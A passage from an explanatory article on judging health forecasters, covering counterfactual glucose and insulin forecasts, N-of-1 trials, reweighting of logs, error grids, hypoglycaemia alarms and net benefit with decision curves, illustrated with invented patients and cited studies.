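Lee and colleagues first generated 100 days of data per virtual adult under the bolus formula above. To imitate human error, they varied the carbohydrate estimate between 80% and 120% of the true amount and the injection time from 15 minutes before the meal to 15 minutes after. They trained a separate network for each adult on 70 of those days, used 15 to choose its settings and kept 15 for testing. On the test days the network was clearly more accurate than Loop.

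Each forecaster's predictions then determined the doses. After every meal, a program drew 50 boluses at random, from zero up to the dose for a meal containing 40% of the day's carbohydrate, and the forecaster predicted four hours of glucose for each one. The program gave the dose whose forecast had the lowest risk score, which counted both low and high glucose. Because the simulator could run all 50 doses, Lee and colleagues could also measure the forecast error on doses that nobody received.

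| | LSTM | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE at 30 minutes, formula doses (mg/dL) | 11.57 | 18.46 |
| RMSE at 30 minutes, candidate doses | 20.69 | 23.98 |
| RMSE at 4 hours, candidate doses | 54.06 | 49.91 |
| RMSE at 4 hours, candidates inside the training pattern | 22.73 | 48.69 |
| RMSE at 4 hours, candidates outside it | 62.83 | 50.40 |
| Time in range when choosing doses | 77.14% | 86.20% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 17.42% | 10.07% |
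| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.34% | 2.56% |

The network's four-hour error almost tripled when the combination of carbohydrate and insulin fell outside the pattern it had trained on. Loop was about equally mediocre in both cases. Median time in range differed by 9 percentage points, or a little over two hours a day. The network's virtual patients also spent more than the advised limit of 4% of the day below 70 mg/dL.

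To find out what the network had learned, Lee and colleagues tested it on meals without insulin and on insulin without meals. It underestimated the rise from carbohydrate and predicted that insulin would raise glucose, much like the last model in the invented example. Loop predicted the correct direction for both.

In the 30-minute rows, the network was more accurate than Loop even on the candidate doses. Insulin and food act over hours, so a developer who tested counterfactual doses at the usual 30-minute horizon would still have picked the forecaster that leads to worse doses.

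This result may not fully apply outside the simulator. Lee and colleagues tested ten virtual adults, one method of choosing doses and only mealtime decisions. The simulator's equations separate the effects of carbohydrate and insulin, as Loop's rules do, which may have favoured Loop. Lee and colleagues don't claim that rules are better than machine learning in general, and they expect neural networks to do better than rules once the networks learn the two effects separately. They also suggest that data from automated pumps, whose doses follow meals less closely, might cause less trouble. But carbohydrate and insulin are just as tightly linked in OhioT1DM, a real dataset that many glucose researchers use as a benchmark, and experiments in 2026 found the same fault in newer models.

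### Replaying the patient

Researchers can easily measure counterfactual error in a simulator by replaying the same virtual patient under every option, as Namazi and Shakeri did to calculate regret.

The method assumes that the simulator's equations respond to each action as the real person would. There is some reason to trust the UVA/Padova simulator on insulin, since the US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of preclinical trials for testing automated insulin systems. It would be little use for comparing Ruth's dinners, because Lee and colleagues' runs described a meal only by its time and grams of carbohydrate. A rice dish and a lentil stew with equal carbohydrate would give identical glucose curves. A simulator also needs settings that match the person, and if a developer estimates those from Ruth's own log, the gaps in the log carry over to the simulator.

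A failure in a simulator is therefore more informative than a pass. A forecaster that gets the direction of insulin's effect wrong there is unsafe, whatever the simulator's equations leave out, but one that gets it right may still be wrong about Ruth.

### Letting chance choose

A randomised trial removes confounding by need because chance decides who gets which action. If a coin flip decided whether Ruth walked, the mix of heavy and light dinners would be about the same on the days she walked and the days she didn't, and the difference in average peak between them would estimate the effect of walking. Across many people, the same procedure estimates the average effect in the group.

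That average applies to an individual only if people respond alike. Suppose the stew lowers the peak by 15 mg/dL for half of the participants and raises it by 15 for the other half. The trial would show no average difference, but Ruth would still have good reason to care which half she is in. Models that try to predict individual responses from trial data have a poor record outside the trial. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues, 2026) cites models that predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to treatment. Their area under the curve (the chance that a model ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it) was over 0.70 within one trial but fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing, in other trials of the same treatments.

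Trials can also test a predictor one action at a time. In the hospital example, patients randomly assigned to receive no call provide a fair test of a model that predicts readmission without a call. Chen and colleagues did this with a trial of 1,518 discharged patients at the University of Michigan, to find out whether a newer risk model was better than the index the hospital already used. The drawback is that the test doesn't use data from the patients who did get calls.

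Including called patients directly in the evaluation can lead to picking the wrong model. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate then favors models that assign high risk to the people the call helps least, since those people return despite it. They instead weight each called patient based on how likely that person was to return without a call and how much the call changes the risk. In their experiments, this chose the better model more reliably than using the uncalled group alone. But both quantities are estimates from other models, so errors in them can affect the final score.

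### Experiments on one person

Ruth could run a trial on herself. In an N-of-1 trial, one person alternates between the options over many periods, ideally in random order, and compares the results. She might draw lots to cook rice on eight evenings and stew on eight others. If a single peak varies by about 11 mg/dL from day to day, roughly what Hengist and colleagues measured for the average rise after repeated meals, the difference between her two averages has a standard error of

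11 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 5.5 mg/dL

and a 95% interval of about 11 either side. That is precise enough to detect a 15-point advantage for the stew. Narrowing the interval to 5 either side would take about 75 evenings.

The method assumes that the effect is stable, so that stew works the same next month as this month, and that the effect of one period doesn't last into the next, a problem Daza calls carryover. Suppose the stew lowers Ruth's peak by 15 after a rice evening but by 21 after a stew evening, because her body is still responding to yesterday's lentils. If the order is random, about half of her stew evenings follow another stew evening, and the trial estimates an advantage of about 18. That is too high for an occasional stew and too low for stew every night. Researchers can leave a gap between periods, called a washout, to let the earlier effect fade, but they have to know how long that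 effect lasts.

Daza's running example shows how fragile the results can be. Two of the researchers on an earlier study tested whether short sleep raised their own glucose. Each trial had eight three-day periods. In the sleep-loss periods, they slept at most four hours on one night, then recovered with two nights of at least six hours. Only one of them provided enough data to analyse. The first analysis found that sleep loss raised the logarithm of glucose by 0.011, or about 1% if these are natural logarithms (p = 0.023). After the researchers revised the statistical model, other predictors explained most of the variation, and the p-value for sleep loss was 0.66.

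N-of-1 trials suit effects that appear and fade quickly, such as those of a dinner. They don't suit a six-month diet programme, because eight periods would take four years, or changes that cannot be reversed. Konigorski and colleagues therefore propose using a large model trained on many people to suggest candidate treatments, with estimates of its uncertainty. When the uncertainty is high, the person tests the candidates in an N-of-1 trial. They argue that a model trained on a population can be relied on without that trial only if the treatment works for everyone, if it works for everyone in a recognisable situation, or if the model has enough information about the person and the context to have learned what is best for every combination. They do not report testing this framework.

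### Reweighting the log

If the records already include some variety in choices, inverse-probability weighting can use it without a new experiment. It weights each record by 1 divided by the probability of the choice made in that situation, so less likely choices count more. Suppose an analyst can use Ruth's food photos to sort her 40 dinners into heavy and light, information her app never used. She walked after 80% of heavy dinners and 20% of light ones.

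| Evening | Number | Probability of that choice | Weight | Number after weighting | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy dinner, walk | 16 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 20 | 180 |
| Heavy dinner, no walk | 4 | 0.2 | 5 | 20 | 200 |
| Light dinner, walk | 4 | 0.2 | 5 | 20 | 130 |
| Light dinner, no walk | 16 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 20 | 150 |

After weighting, heavy and light dinners are equally common with and without a walk. The average peak is (180 + 130) ÷ 2 = 155 with a walk and (200 + 150) ÷ 2 = 175 without, so the estimated effect of walking is −20, which is correct.

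The same weights can correct a predictor's score. The predictor that reversed the effect of walking predicted 170 with a walk and 160 without, so it misses by 10 on half of the weighted evenings and by 40 on the other half. Its RMSE rises from 20 to √((100 + 1,600) ÷ 2), or about 29. The predictor with the correct effect stays at 25, so it now has the lower error.

This method depends on two assumptions. First, the analyst must know every reason that affects both the choice and the outcome. If Ruth also skips her walk when she is ill, and illness raises her glucose, the weights above are wrong, and the error can't be detected from the table. Second, every option must have had some chance of being chosen in every situation. If Ruth had always walked after heavy dinners, there would be no data on heavy dinners without a walk, and the weight would be 1 divided by 0. A hospital that calls every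 patient above a cutoff has this problem, and Chen and colleagues rule out the method for such cases. A strict bolus formula causes the same problem.

When the probability of an action is small but not zero, the estimate is sensitive to an error in one measurement. In Ruth's table, four light-dinner walks stand in for twenty, so a 40 mg/dL sensor error on one of them would shift the estimated average for walking by 5 mg/dL, compared with 1.25 mg/dL for the same error on a heavy-dinner walk.

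People can make their own logs more useful by randomising some of their choices. On evenings when Ruth doesn't mind either way, she could toss a coin and note that she did. She then knows the exact probability of each option, and no hidden reason affects the choice. Researchers do something similar in a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each participant's treatment at many decision points.

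### Scoring with a second model

The easiest approach is to use a model to predict what would have happened and treat its prediction as the truth. This requires no new data and works for any set of possible actions, so it is common in published what-if systems. It assumes that the scoring model estimates the effects correctly and does not share the mistakes of the model under test.

The second assumption fails most obviously when one model does both jobs. Suppose an agent compares forecasts for ten versions of Ruth's dinner that would all give her the same real peak, and the forecast errors are independent with a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL. The lowest of the ten forecasts will on average be 31 mg/dL below the real peak, so the agent will report an improvement of about that size even though the changes did nothing.

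If a second predictor with unrelated errors scored the winning dinner, the false improvement would average zero. If its errors had the same spread but a correlation of 0.8 with those of the first, about 25 of the 31 points would remain. Two predictors trained on the same people's logs are likely to share errors, because their training data came from the same behaviour policy.

The meal-revising agent built by Huang and colleagues has this problem. On the dataset described earlier, the full search lowered predicted glucose exposure to 142.69, compared with 161.34 without ingredient swaps and 189.83 with swaps but without repeated rounds of revision. A wider search should find better meals, but it also finds more meals whose glucose exposure the predictor underestimates, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement is real. Their second predictor, GluFormer, is a weak check because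 it was trained on the same people's records with the same procedure. A stronger check would use one predictor to choose the meals and another, trained on different data, to score them.

Huang and colleagues report an RMSE of 10.39 mg/dL over the two hours after a meal on this dataset, against 12.94 for GluFormer. That is a good result for the meals people chose. The agent's revisions are designed to differ from those meals, so this result does not show how accurate the predictor is on them.

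Subramanian and Rahmani had no second model to compare with, and relied on the two checks described earlier for their what-if simulations of students' sleep and activity. One check, forecast error, was measured on days the students actually lived, so it is error under the behaviour policy. The other, the share of simulated values within realistic limits, may be high partly because the simulation clips each value to such limits before using it for the next step.

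Some of the simulated effects may also be built in. In the high-activity scenario, the students' average activity score rose by 14.8 points. But the simulation starts by changing the activity score, and each variable's forecast uses its own previous value, so the rise partly follows from the assumption. The predicted effects on other measures, such as heart rate, are more interesting but also more exposed to confounding. For example, a student with a fever sleeps badly and has a fast pulse, and a model with no record of the fever may attribute the fast pulse to the lost sleep.

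Simulated randomisation does not avoid this problem. Daza describes model-twin randomisation, in which two researchers fitted a model to their own wearable data and used it to simulate a trial of how walking pace affects sleep. The simulation assigns the pace at random, but this removes the confounding only if the fitted model has already accounted for it.

### Predicting change and choosing a programme

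HealthFormer faced a more demanding test, because its developers compared its forecasts with what happened to people in a trial. Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues trained it on the records of about 12,000 people, covering 667 kinds of measurement from blood tests to sleep (*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, 2026). It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it predicts the next measurement in a person's history. To simulate a drug, the researchers add entries for the drug to the history and have the model predict a later measurement.

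The trial followed 200 people through six months of a nutrition programme. HealthFormer had not trained on them, although the same research group had run the trial with the same type of glucose sensor. The main text gives correlations between predicted and observed changes from 0.49 for HbA1c (a marker of average blood glucose over recent months) to 0.89 for triglycerides (a type of blood fat). The triglyceride figure comes from 13 people, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.97, and the range leaves out HDL cholesterol, which had a correlation of 0.44 from 15 people. Among the six measures with at least 190 people, the correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.78, the highest for diastolic blood pressure. HealthFormer also had a lower average error than a forecast of no change on nine of the ten measures.

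These are respectable results for forecasting, but the forecasts used the six months of sensor readings and food logs, and any clinic visits along the way. A person deciding whether to begin a programme has only the starting measurements. When the model had only those, its average correlation across the six measures was 0.39, compared with 0.64 when it had all the data.

Even a very high correlation would not show that a model can help people choose between programmes. Suppose fasting glucose changes over six months with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, for reasons that would apply under any programme, such as a high starting value drifting back towards normal. Suppose also that programme A gives a result 3 mg/dL better than programme B for half of the people and 3 mg/dL worse for the rest. A model that predicts the shared variation perfectly, but none of the difference between programmes,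 will have a correlation of 0.96 with the observed changes under programme A. For each person, it will forecast the same change under both programmes, so it will not help them choose.

Lutsker and colleagues also compared HealthFormer with published trials, which comes closer to measuring error on actions nobody took. They simulated each trial's treatment in an artificial population matched to its participants. The predicted effect had the right direction in all 41 comparisons and fell within the published 95% interval in 30. This is evidence that the model has learned something about treatments, but a person choosing between two drugs needs to know the difference between their effects. One trial found that rosuvastatin lowered LDL cholesterol by 46% and atorvastatin by 37%. HealthFormer predicted 24.7% and 25.1%, which are nearly equal and slightly favour atorvastatin, the less effective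 drug in the trial.

The paper attributes HealthFormer's underestimates of the strongest drugs' effects partly to training data in which few people had changes that large, and partly to records that did not distinguish high doses of statins from moderate ones. In a separate twelve-month simulation, the predicted order of five cholesterol treatments matched the published ranking. Together, these results suggest that HealthFormer can sometimes rank treatments correctly for a group, but leave open whether it can do so for one person.

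Lutsker and colleagues state that their forecasts do not estimate how the same person would fare under alternative treatments, which would require outcomes under several treatments for each participant. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a review that screened 1,455 records, likewise treats forecasting, simulating an action and comparing actions as separate abilities that need separate evidence.

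The nutrition trial could have supplied some of that evidence. According to the title of its original report, it compared a diet designed around each person's glucose responses with a Mediterranean diet, but the correlations pool all 200 participants. A direct test would forecast each person's change under both diets from the starting measurements alone, then group people by the diet with the better forecast. If the model can identify the better diet for each person, people randomly assigned to the diet with their better forecast should have done better than similar people assigned to the other one.

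## Choosing whether to act: error grids, alarms and net benefit

Choosing between two diets requires a forecast for each. Many decisions look simpler because the only options are to act or do nothing. Owen, another invented example, has type 1 diabetes and wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump. When his app forecasts low glucose, he can eat glucose tablets or carry on. If the forecast is wrong, he may eat tablets he didn't need, or carry on and go low. Diabetes researchers have weighed these mistakes against each other since the 1980s, first for glucose meters and later for forecasts.

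### Error grids

An error grid plots measured glucose against true glucose, with zones that group errors by the treatment mistake they would cause. William Clarke and colleagues introduced the first one in *Evaluating clinical accuracy of systems for self-monitoring of blood glucose* (1987), because most studies of home meters judged accuracy in ways that gave little information about treatment. The zones below follow the description in *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo*, and the readings are invented.

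| Zone | Effect of the error | True value (mg/dL) | Reading (mg/dL) | Error (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within 20% of the true value | 240 | 200 | 40 |
| B | More than 20% off, but treatment stays acceptable | 160 | 200 | 40 |
| C | Prompts treatment the person doesn't need | 120 | 240 | 120 |
| D | Hides a high or a low | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| E | Shows a low as a high, or a high as a low | 60 | 200 | 140 |

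Three of these errors are 40 mg/dL, so they count equally toward MAE. Owen would correct a high in the first case, might take a little extra insulin in the second, and would leave a low untreated in the zone D case.

Later grids took their borders from surveys of clinicians. Joan Parkes and colleagues surveyed 100 endocrinologists for a grid published in 2000. According to *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring*, it came in two versions, because people with type 2 diabetes can tolerate larger errors than people with type 1. *The hypoglycaemia error grid* describes a grid for children with congenital hyperinsulinism, a condition in which the body makes too much insulin. The researchers asked specialists to rate the risk of hypothetical mismatches between a sensor and a fingerstick test, from none to severe. They then averaged the ratings for every pair of values from 0 to 10 mmol/L (180 mg/dL)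 in steps of 0.1, about 10,000 pairs.

The surveillance error grid of 2014 drew on a larger panel, made up of 206 diabetes clinicians and 28 other people according to *Experimental and probabilistic model validation of ultrasonic MEMS transceiver*, across four treatment scenarios. It shows risk in graded colours. *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* converts those colours to a score from 0 to 4 and averages it over a model's forecasts to give an average error weighted by danger. The Diabetes Technology Society, which had led the work on the surveillance grid, replaced it in 2024. *The Diabetes Technology Society error grid and trend accuracy matrix* describes the new grid, for which the society convened 89 experts. They smoothed the borders and defined five zones, A to E, that are the same for fingerstick meters and continuous monitors.

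### What a grid adds to average error

Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *MetaboNet-Bench*, applied the society's grid to forecasts. They compared eight forecasters on public records of glucose, insulin and meals from people with type 1 diabetes who use pumps. These are five of the eight, forecasting 30 minutes ahead:

| Forecaster | RMSE (mg/dL) | Zone A | Zones C to E |
|---|---|---|---|
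| GluForecast (the team's own transformer) | 19.95 | 87.65% | 0.53% |
| LSTM | 20.06 | 87.44% | 0.53% |
| Ridge regression | 22.03 | 85.34% | 0.82% |
| Repeat the last reading | 26.28 | 80.77% | 1.37% |
| Extend the last 15 minutes in a straight line | 30.60 | 77.03% | 2.59% |

All eight forecasters rank in the same order by RMSE and by share of predictions in zone A, so the grid did not change which model looked best. This is expected because zone A depends mostly on the size of the error. For glucose monitors, the society's paper found that each extra percentage point in zone A went with a fall of about 0.33 points in the mean absolute relative difference (MARD), the average error as a percentage of the true value. When Jeffries and colleagues gave a model more kinds of data, one measure sometimes improved while the other worsened. Adding carbohydrate records to glucose improved the LSTM's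 RMSE from 20.59 to 20.46, but its share in zone A fell from 86.92% to 86.34%.

Forecasting studies often report the combined share of forecasts in zones A and B as "clinically acceptable". Repeating the last reading puts 98.6% of forecasts in those zones, but this method always predicts no change, so it can never warn Owen of a change. *Evaluation of a Model for Glycemic Prediction in Critically Ill Surgical Patients* reports that all 9,405 forecasts for five patients fell in zones A and B of Clarke's grid, although the model correctly predicted only 53.6% of the raised values and the test data contained no lows.

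Splitting the results by glucose range changed the ranking. The straight line had the worst RMSE overall, but for horizons of up to 30 minutes it was the best forecaster of readings in the lowest range. Jeffries and colleagues conclude that trained models may generalise poorly in that range. But their comparison favours the straight line because it includes only moments when glucose turned out to be low. A forecaster that always predicted 60 mg/dL would be within 10 mg/dL of every reading between 50 and 70, but it would be useless because it would also predict a low after every meal. A fair test also has to count predicted lows that did not happen.

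A grid built for meters has two further problems when used to judge forecasts, and the first is timing. A meter reading and its reference value describe the same moment, whereas a forecast has to arrive early enough to use. Suppose Owen's glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute and his app's forecast runs 15 minutes late, so it is 15 mg/dL too high. The forecast stays within 20% of the true value, and therefore in Clarke's zone A, until his glucose reaches 75. But it doesn't drop below 70 until his glucose is down to 55.

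The Diabetes Technology Society added a separate matrix for trends, which compares the rate of glucose change a sensor displays with the true rate. According to Healio (2025), it assigns extreme risk when the sensor greatly overstates how fast glucose is rising, which could lead someone to inject too much insulin. In a combined dataset, 73% of sensor trends matched the reference and none was an extreme error. The matrix evaluates how accurately a sensor reports the current trend, so it covers only part of what Owen needs from a forecast.

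The other problem is that Owen can change the outcome. If the app forecasts 60 and he eats tablets and reaches 100, the grid records a forecast 40% below the true value, even though the forecast helped him avoid the low. The grid's borders also reflect other people's judgement of a typical patient. *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia*, which had to use a grid made for people with type 1 diabetes, cautions that the grid may not reflect the accuracy newborns need.

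### Alarms on a budget

Namazi and Shakeri tested forecasts as alarms, counting both missed lows and false alarms. Their records came from four clinical trials of automated insulin pumps: one in people aged 14 to 71, one in children aged 6 to 13, one in children under 6 and one in people aged 6 to 79. A low began at the first of three consecutive glucose readings below 70 mg/dL. After each alarm, the system waited at least an hour before sounding another. An alarm was correct if a low began within the next hour and false otherwise.

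Raising the alarm's cutoff catches more lows but causes more false alarms, so models can be compared fairly only at similar false-alarm rates. Namazi and Shakeri therefore chose each model's cutoff on one group of patients, aiming for two false alarms a day, and tested it on different patients. The trained models caused between 1.94 and 2.78 false alarms a day on those patients, so the match was approximate.

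Recall is the share of lows that an alarm caught, and it depends heavily on how much notice the alarm must give. Among the children under 6, a neural network called a GRU caught 90.9% of lows with at least five minutes' notice but only 49.5% with at least 15. Tablets take time to work, so the 15-minute figure is more useful to a parent.

Average recall at 15 minutes fell from 67.6% to 49.5% after insulin doses. Namazi and Shakeri compared eight trained models in each of four trials, and in all 32 comparisons recall was lower for lows that began within half an hour of a bolus. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 19 of them. The trial of people aged 14 to 71 had only 32 such lows, from 11 people, so its estimates are rough. Among the children aged 6 to 13, one model's recall was 60.1% for other lows and 30.3% for those soon after a bolus.

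The most accurate model was usually not the best alarm. This table gives the leading trained model on each measure, with RMSE and grid zones for forecasts 60 minutes ahead:

| Trial | Lowest RMSE (mg/dL) | Fewest forecasts in Parkes zones C to E | Highest recall with 15 minutes' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 14 to 71 | AttenGluco, 22.0 | PatchMLP, 0.60% | DLinear, 91.6% |
| Ages 6 to 13 | GRU, 30.7 | AttenGluco, 2.25% | AttenGluco, 60.4% |
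| Under 6 | GRU, 29.5 | Glimmer*, 2.04% | GRU, 49.5% |
| Ages 6 to 79 | GRU, 24.1 | Glimmer*, 1.06% | DLinear, 85.5% |

The model with the lowest RMSE gave the best warnings in only one of the four trials, and the same was true of the model with the fewest forecasts in the dangerous zones. Many of the differences between models are small enough to be chance. The clearest difference was in the trial of people aged 6 to 79, where DLinear, a simple linear model, and the GRU both caused 2.22 false alarms a day. DLinear caught 85.5% of lows (interval 83.6 to 87.4) and the GRU caught 79.3% (76.8 to 81.9), although the GRU's RMSE was 2.3 mg/dL lower. DLinear cannot help choose an insulin dose, because its glucose forecast does not respond to insulin.

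Accepting two false alarms a day is also a judgement. In the trial of people aged 14 to 71, the test patients had 641 lows in about 1,516 days, or 0.42 a day. DLinear predicted nearly all of them at least five minutes ahead, but it also gave 2.56 false alarms a day, so about six of every seven alarms were false. Whether the alarms are worth having depends on how many needless tablets Owen would take to avoid one low.

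### From four outcomes to net benefit

The answer to that question fixes the risk at which he should act. Four results are possible, and each has a utility:

- a: he acts, and he would otherwise have gone low (a true positive)
- b: he acts, and he would have been fine (a false positive)
- c: he doesn't act, and he goes low (a false negative)
- d: he doesn't act, and he is fine (a true negative)

If the risk of a low is p, acting has an expected utility of pa + (1 − p)b, and leaving things alone has pc + (1 − p)d. Acting is better when

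p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b)

Write B for a − c, the benefit of acting when he needs to, and H for d − b, the harm of acting when he doesn't. The two options tie at the decision threshold t, where

t ÷ (1 − t) = H ÷ B, or t = H ÷ (H + B)

If avoiding a low is worth nine times as much to Owen as avoiding needless tablets, his threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If the two mattered equally, it would be 50%.

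A model's total utility adds up the four results over everyone who uses it. Let TP, FP, FN and TN be the shares of people with each result, and let π be the share who would have the event if nobody acted. Then FN = π − TP and TN = 1 − π − FP, so

utility = aTP + bFP + cFN + dTN = [cπ + d(1 − π)] + B × TP − H × FP

The part in square brackets is the utility if nobody acts. It is the same whichever model people use, so it can't affect a comparison between models. Dropping it and dividing the rest by B gives

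net benefit = TP − FP × t ÷ (1 − t)

The statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced net benefit in 2006. Its unit is the value of one true positive, and it subtracts each false positive, weighted by the odds of the threshold. Suppose 1,000 people use a model, 100 of them would have the event if they didn't act, and everyone's threshold is 10%. Each false positive then offsets one-ninth of a true positive.

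| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 80 | 200 | 0.080 − 0.200 ÷ 9 = 0.058 |
| Everyone acts | 100 | 900 | 0.100 − 0.900 ÷ 9 = 0 |
| Nobody acts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Following the model is as good as having 58 of the 1,000 people act correctly, with no false alarms. If everyone acts, the net benefit is zero because the average risk, 10%, equals the threshold.

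The same calculation gives a rough net benefit for the alarms in the trial of people aged 14 to 71. With 15 minutes' notice, DLinear caught 91.6% of the 0.42 lows a day, or about 0.39, and caused 2.56 false alarms a day. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.39 − 2.56 ÷ 9, or about 0.10 true positives a day. At a threshold of 20%, it is 0.39 − 2.56 ÷ 4, or about −0.25, so the user would be better off with the alarm switched off or set to sound less often. The break-even threshold is about 13%. Anyone who sets a limit on false alarms is therefore also choosing a threshold, usually without calculating it.

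Net benefit can rank models very differently from the usual measures. In *Applicability Area*, Liu, Wei and Lehmann fitted 40 models to a dataset on diabetes in Pima women and scored each by how wide a range of circumstances it was useful in, given the harms and benefits of treatment. The best model by that score ranked 23rd by area under the curve (AUROC), which measures how well a model ranks people by risk. In other comparisons, models differ little on either measure. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery by Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026), describes a comparison on more than 220,000 adults. Machine learning models had an AUROC of about 0.83, against 0.82 for the established score, and some advantage in net benefit, but the investigators judged the clinical effect to be modest. Magouliotis and colleagues found that few studies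 of such models report net benefit.

### Decision curves and whose threshold to use

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually alongside the curves for everyone acting and nobody acting. Here are some points on an invented curve for the model above, with the same 1,000 people and 100 events:

| Threshold | True positives | False positives | Net benefit, model | Net benefit, everyone acts |
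|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99 | 600 | 0.087 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 92 | 400 | 0.071 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 80 | 200 | 0.058 | 0 |
| 20% | 50 | 80 | 0.030 | −0.125 |
| 40% | 22 | 36 | −0.002 | −0.500 |

At a threshold of 2%, the model is barely better than having everyone act, because almost everyone should. At 40%, it does slight harm. Of the 58 people whose predicted risk was 40% or more, 22 (38%) had the event, so the model overstated their risk and some people acted who shouldn't have. Someone choosing between two models compares their curves at the same threshold. If one curve is higher across every threshold that users might reasonably have, that model is the better choice whatever each user's exact threshold is.

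A decision curve also assumes that a fixed share of people have the event, and Liu and colleagues object that this share varies from clinic to clinic and from person to person. The model above catches 80% of events and wrongly flags 200 of the 900 other people, or 22%. If those rates stay the same and the threshold is 10%, Liu and colleagues' formulas show that following the model is the best strategy wherever between 3% and 30% of people have the event. Below that range nobody should act, and above it everyone should.

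In a clinic, a guideline often sets the threshold. UK doctors use a ten-year risk of 10% when prescribing statins, which lower cholesterol. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026), in *The continuous net benefit*, point out that one threshold doesn't suit everybody. A patient with liver disease may need a higher risk before statins are worthwhile, and some patients prefer to wait.

With a personal predictor, the user bears the consequences of both missed events and false alarms, so the threshold should be the user's own, and it can change within a day. Owen's may be 10% at his desk but about 3% when he is asleep and alone, if he values avoiding a low then 29 times as much as avoiding needless tablets. An app could ask him how many unnecessary snacks he would accept to prevent one low and calculate the threshold from his answer. The same alarm can justify different actions depending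 on the threshold. By the pooled figures from Yang and colleagues' review, an alarm raises a 5% risk of an event to about 17%, so Owen should eat if his threshold is 10% but not if it is 25%.

### One score for many thresholds

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues show that selecting the model with the largest area under its decision curve can be a mistake when users have different thresholds or use one prediction for several decisions. Net benefit is measured in true positives, so adding it up across people assumes that a true positive is worth the same to each of them.

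Suppose all of an alarm's users find needless tablets equally annoying, but half of them value avoiding a low nine times as much as avoiding a needless tablet, and the other half value the two equally. Their thresholds are then 10% and 50%. Model P has the higher net benefit for the first group, by 0.01, and model Q for the second, by 0.02. Net benefit is counted in true positives, and a true positive is worth avoiding nine needless tablets to the first group and one to the second. Counted in needless tablets avoided, P's advantage is 0.09 and Q's is 0.02, so P is better for these users as a whole, even though the plain average of net benefit favours Q.

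The continuous net benefit corrects this by weighting each threshold by how much is at stake there:

continuous net benefit = ∫ ω(t) × [TP(t) ÷ t − FP(t) ÷ (1 − t)] dt, where ω = 1 ÷ (1/B + 1/H)

Substituting t = H ÷ (H + B) reduces the expression inside the integral to B × TP − H × FP, the total utility from before. The integral therefore adds up utility over all the decisions, and a constant can then rescale the result into average true positives. The weight ω depends mostly on whichever of B and H is smaller. If a true positive gains ten quality-adjusted life years (years of life, adjusted for health) and a false positive loses half a year, ω is 0.48. Doubling the benefit raises it only to 0.49, while doubling the harm raises it to 0.91.

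Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, built with data from the Framingham Heart Study. For decisions about lifestyle advice and monitoring, they weighted thresholds between 5% and 10%, giving more weight to those nearer 10%. The fullest model scored 8.3 true positives per 100 people, and a model with fewer inputs scored 7.3. A version of the full model that showed patients only whether their risk was high or low scored 8.2, so hiding the exact percentage barely lowered the score. The argument against using an unweighted area is sound, but in these examples it gave the same ranking, because the better models were better across the whole range.

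The Brier score is the mean squared error of a probability forecast, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues show that setting ω = t(1 − t) in the same formula makes the difference in continuous net benefit between two models equal to half the difference in their Brier scores, with the sign reversed because a lower Brier score is better. Comparing models by Brier score therefore averages their performance over every threshold from 0 to 1, with the most weight at 50%. Few health decisions have thresholds near 50%, because the benefit of treating someone who needs it usually outweighs the harm of treating someone who doesn't.

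This can reverse a ranking. Suppose that an alarm's users face four equally common situations, in which the risk of a low is 2%, 14%, 60% and 90%. Model P forecasts the correct risk in the two dangerous situations, but forecasts 8%, the average, for both of the safer ones. Model Q forecasts the correct risk in the two safer situations, but 75% for both dangerous ones. P has the better Brier score, 0.119 against 0.129. At a threshold of 10%, though, both models lead people to act in the dangerous situations, so P's extra precision there doesn't change any decisions. Q also leads people to act when the risk is 14%, while P's forecast of 8% does not, so Q's net benefit is higher by 0.011.

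### Guessed thresholds

In published work, the researcher usually supplies the numbers these methods depend on. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues chose their weights after discussion with one clinician. They warn that their confidence intervals account for chance in which patients were sampled, but not for uncertainty about the right threshold. They advise against using the measure when nobody can estimate the weights even roughly, and recommend publishing the decision curve alongside it.

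A measure that needs no threshold still involves a judgement about how much each error matters. In *Making machine learning matter to clinicians*, Ehrmann, Joshi and colleagues (2023) suggest a test without a threshold that measures how much a model reduces a doctor's uncertainty. It uses entropy, which is high when many diagnoses seem about equally likely and zero when one seems certain. They acknowledge that a model can do well on the test by being "confidently wrong", and that one that always gives a single diagnosis a probability of 100% would score very well. They propose the test only for screening models early in development and call net benefit the best single measure of a model's clinical use. The Brier score and RMSE also have no threshold to set, but they still weight errors, and the person using the forecast can't change the weights, whereas Owen can at least correct a guessed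 threshold.

### Risk, benefit and people who already acted

A harder objection is that Owen also needs to know how much the tablets would help, and a risk forecast gives only his chance of going low if he does nothing. Net benefit uses a single B, the average benefit of acting for people who would otherwise have the event. Ranking people by risk is the same as ranking them by benefit only if the action prevents the same share of events for everyone.

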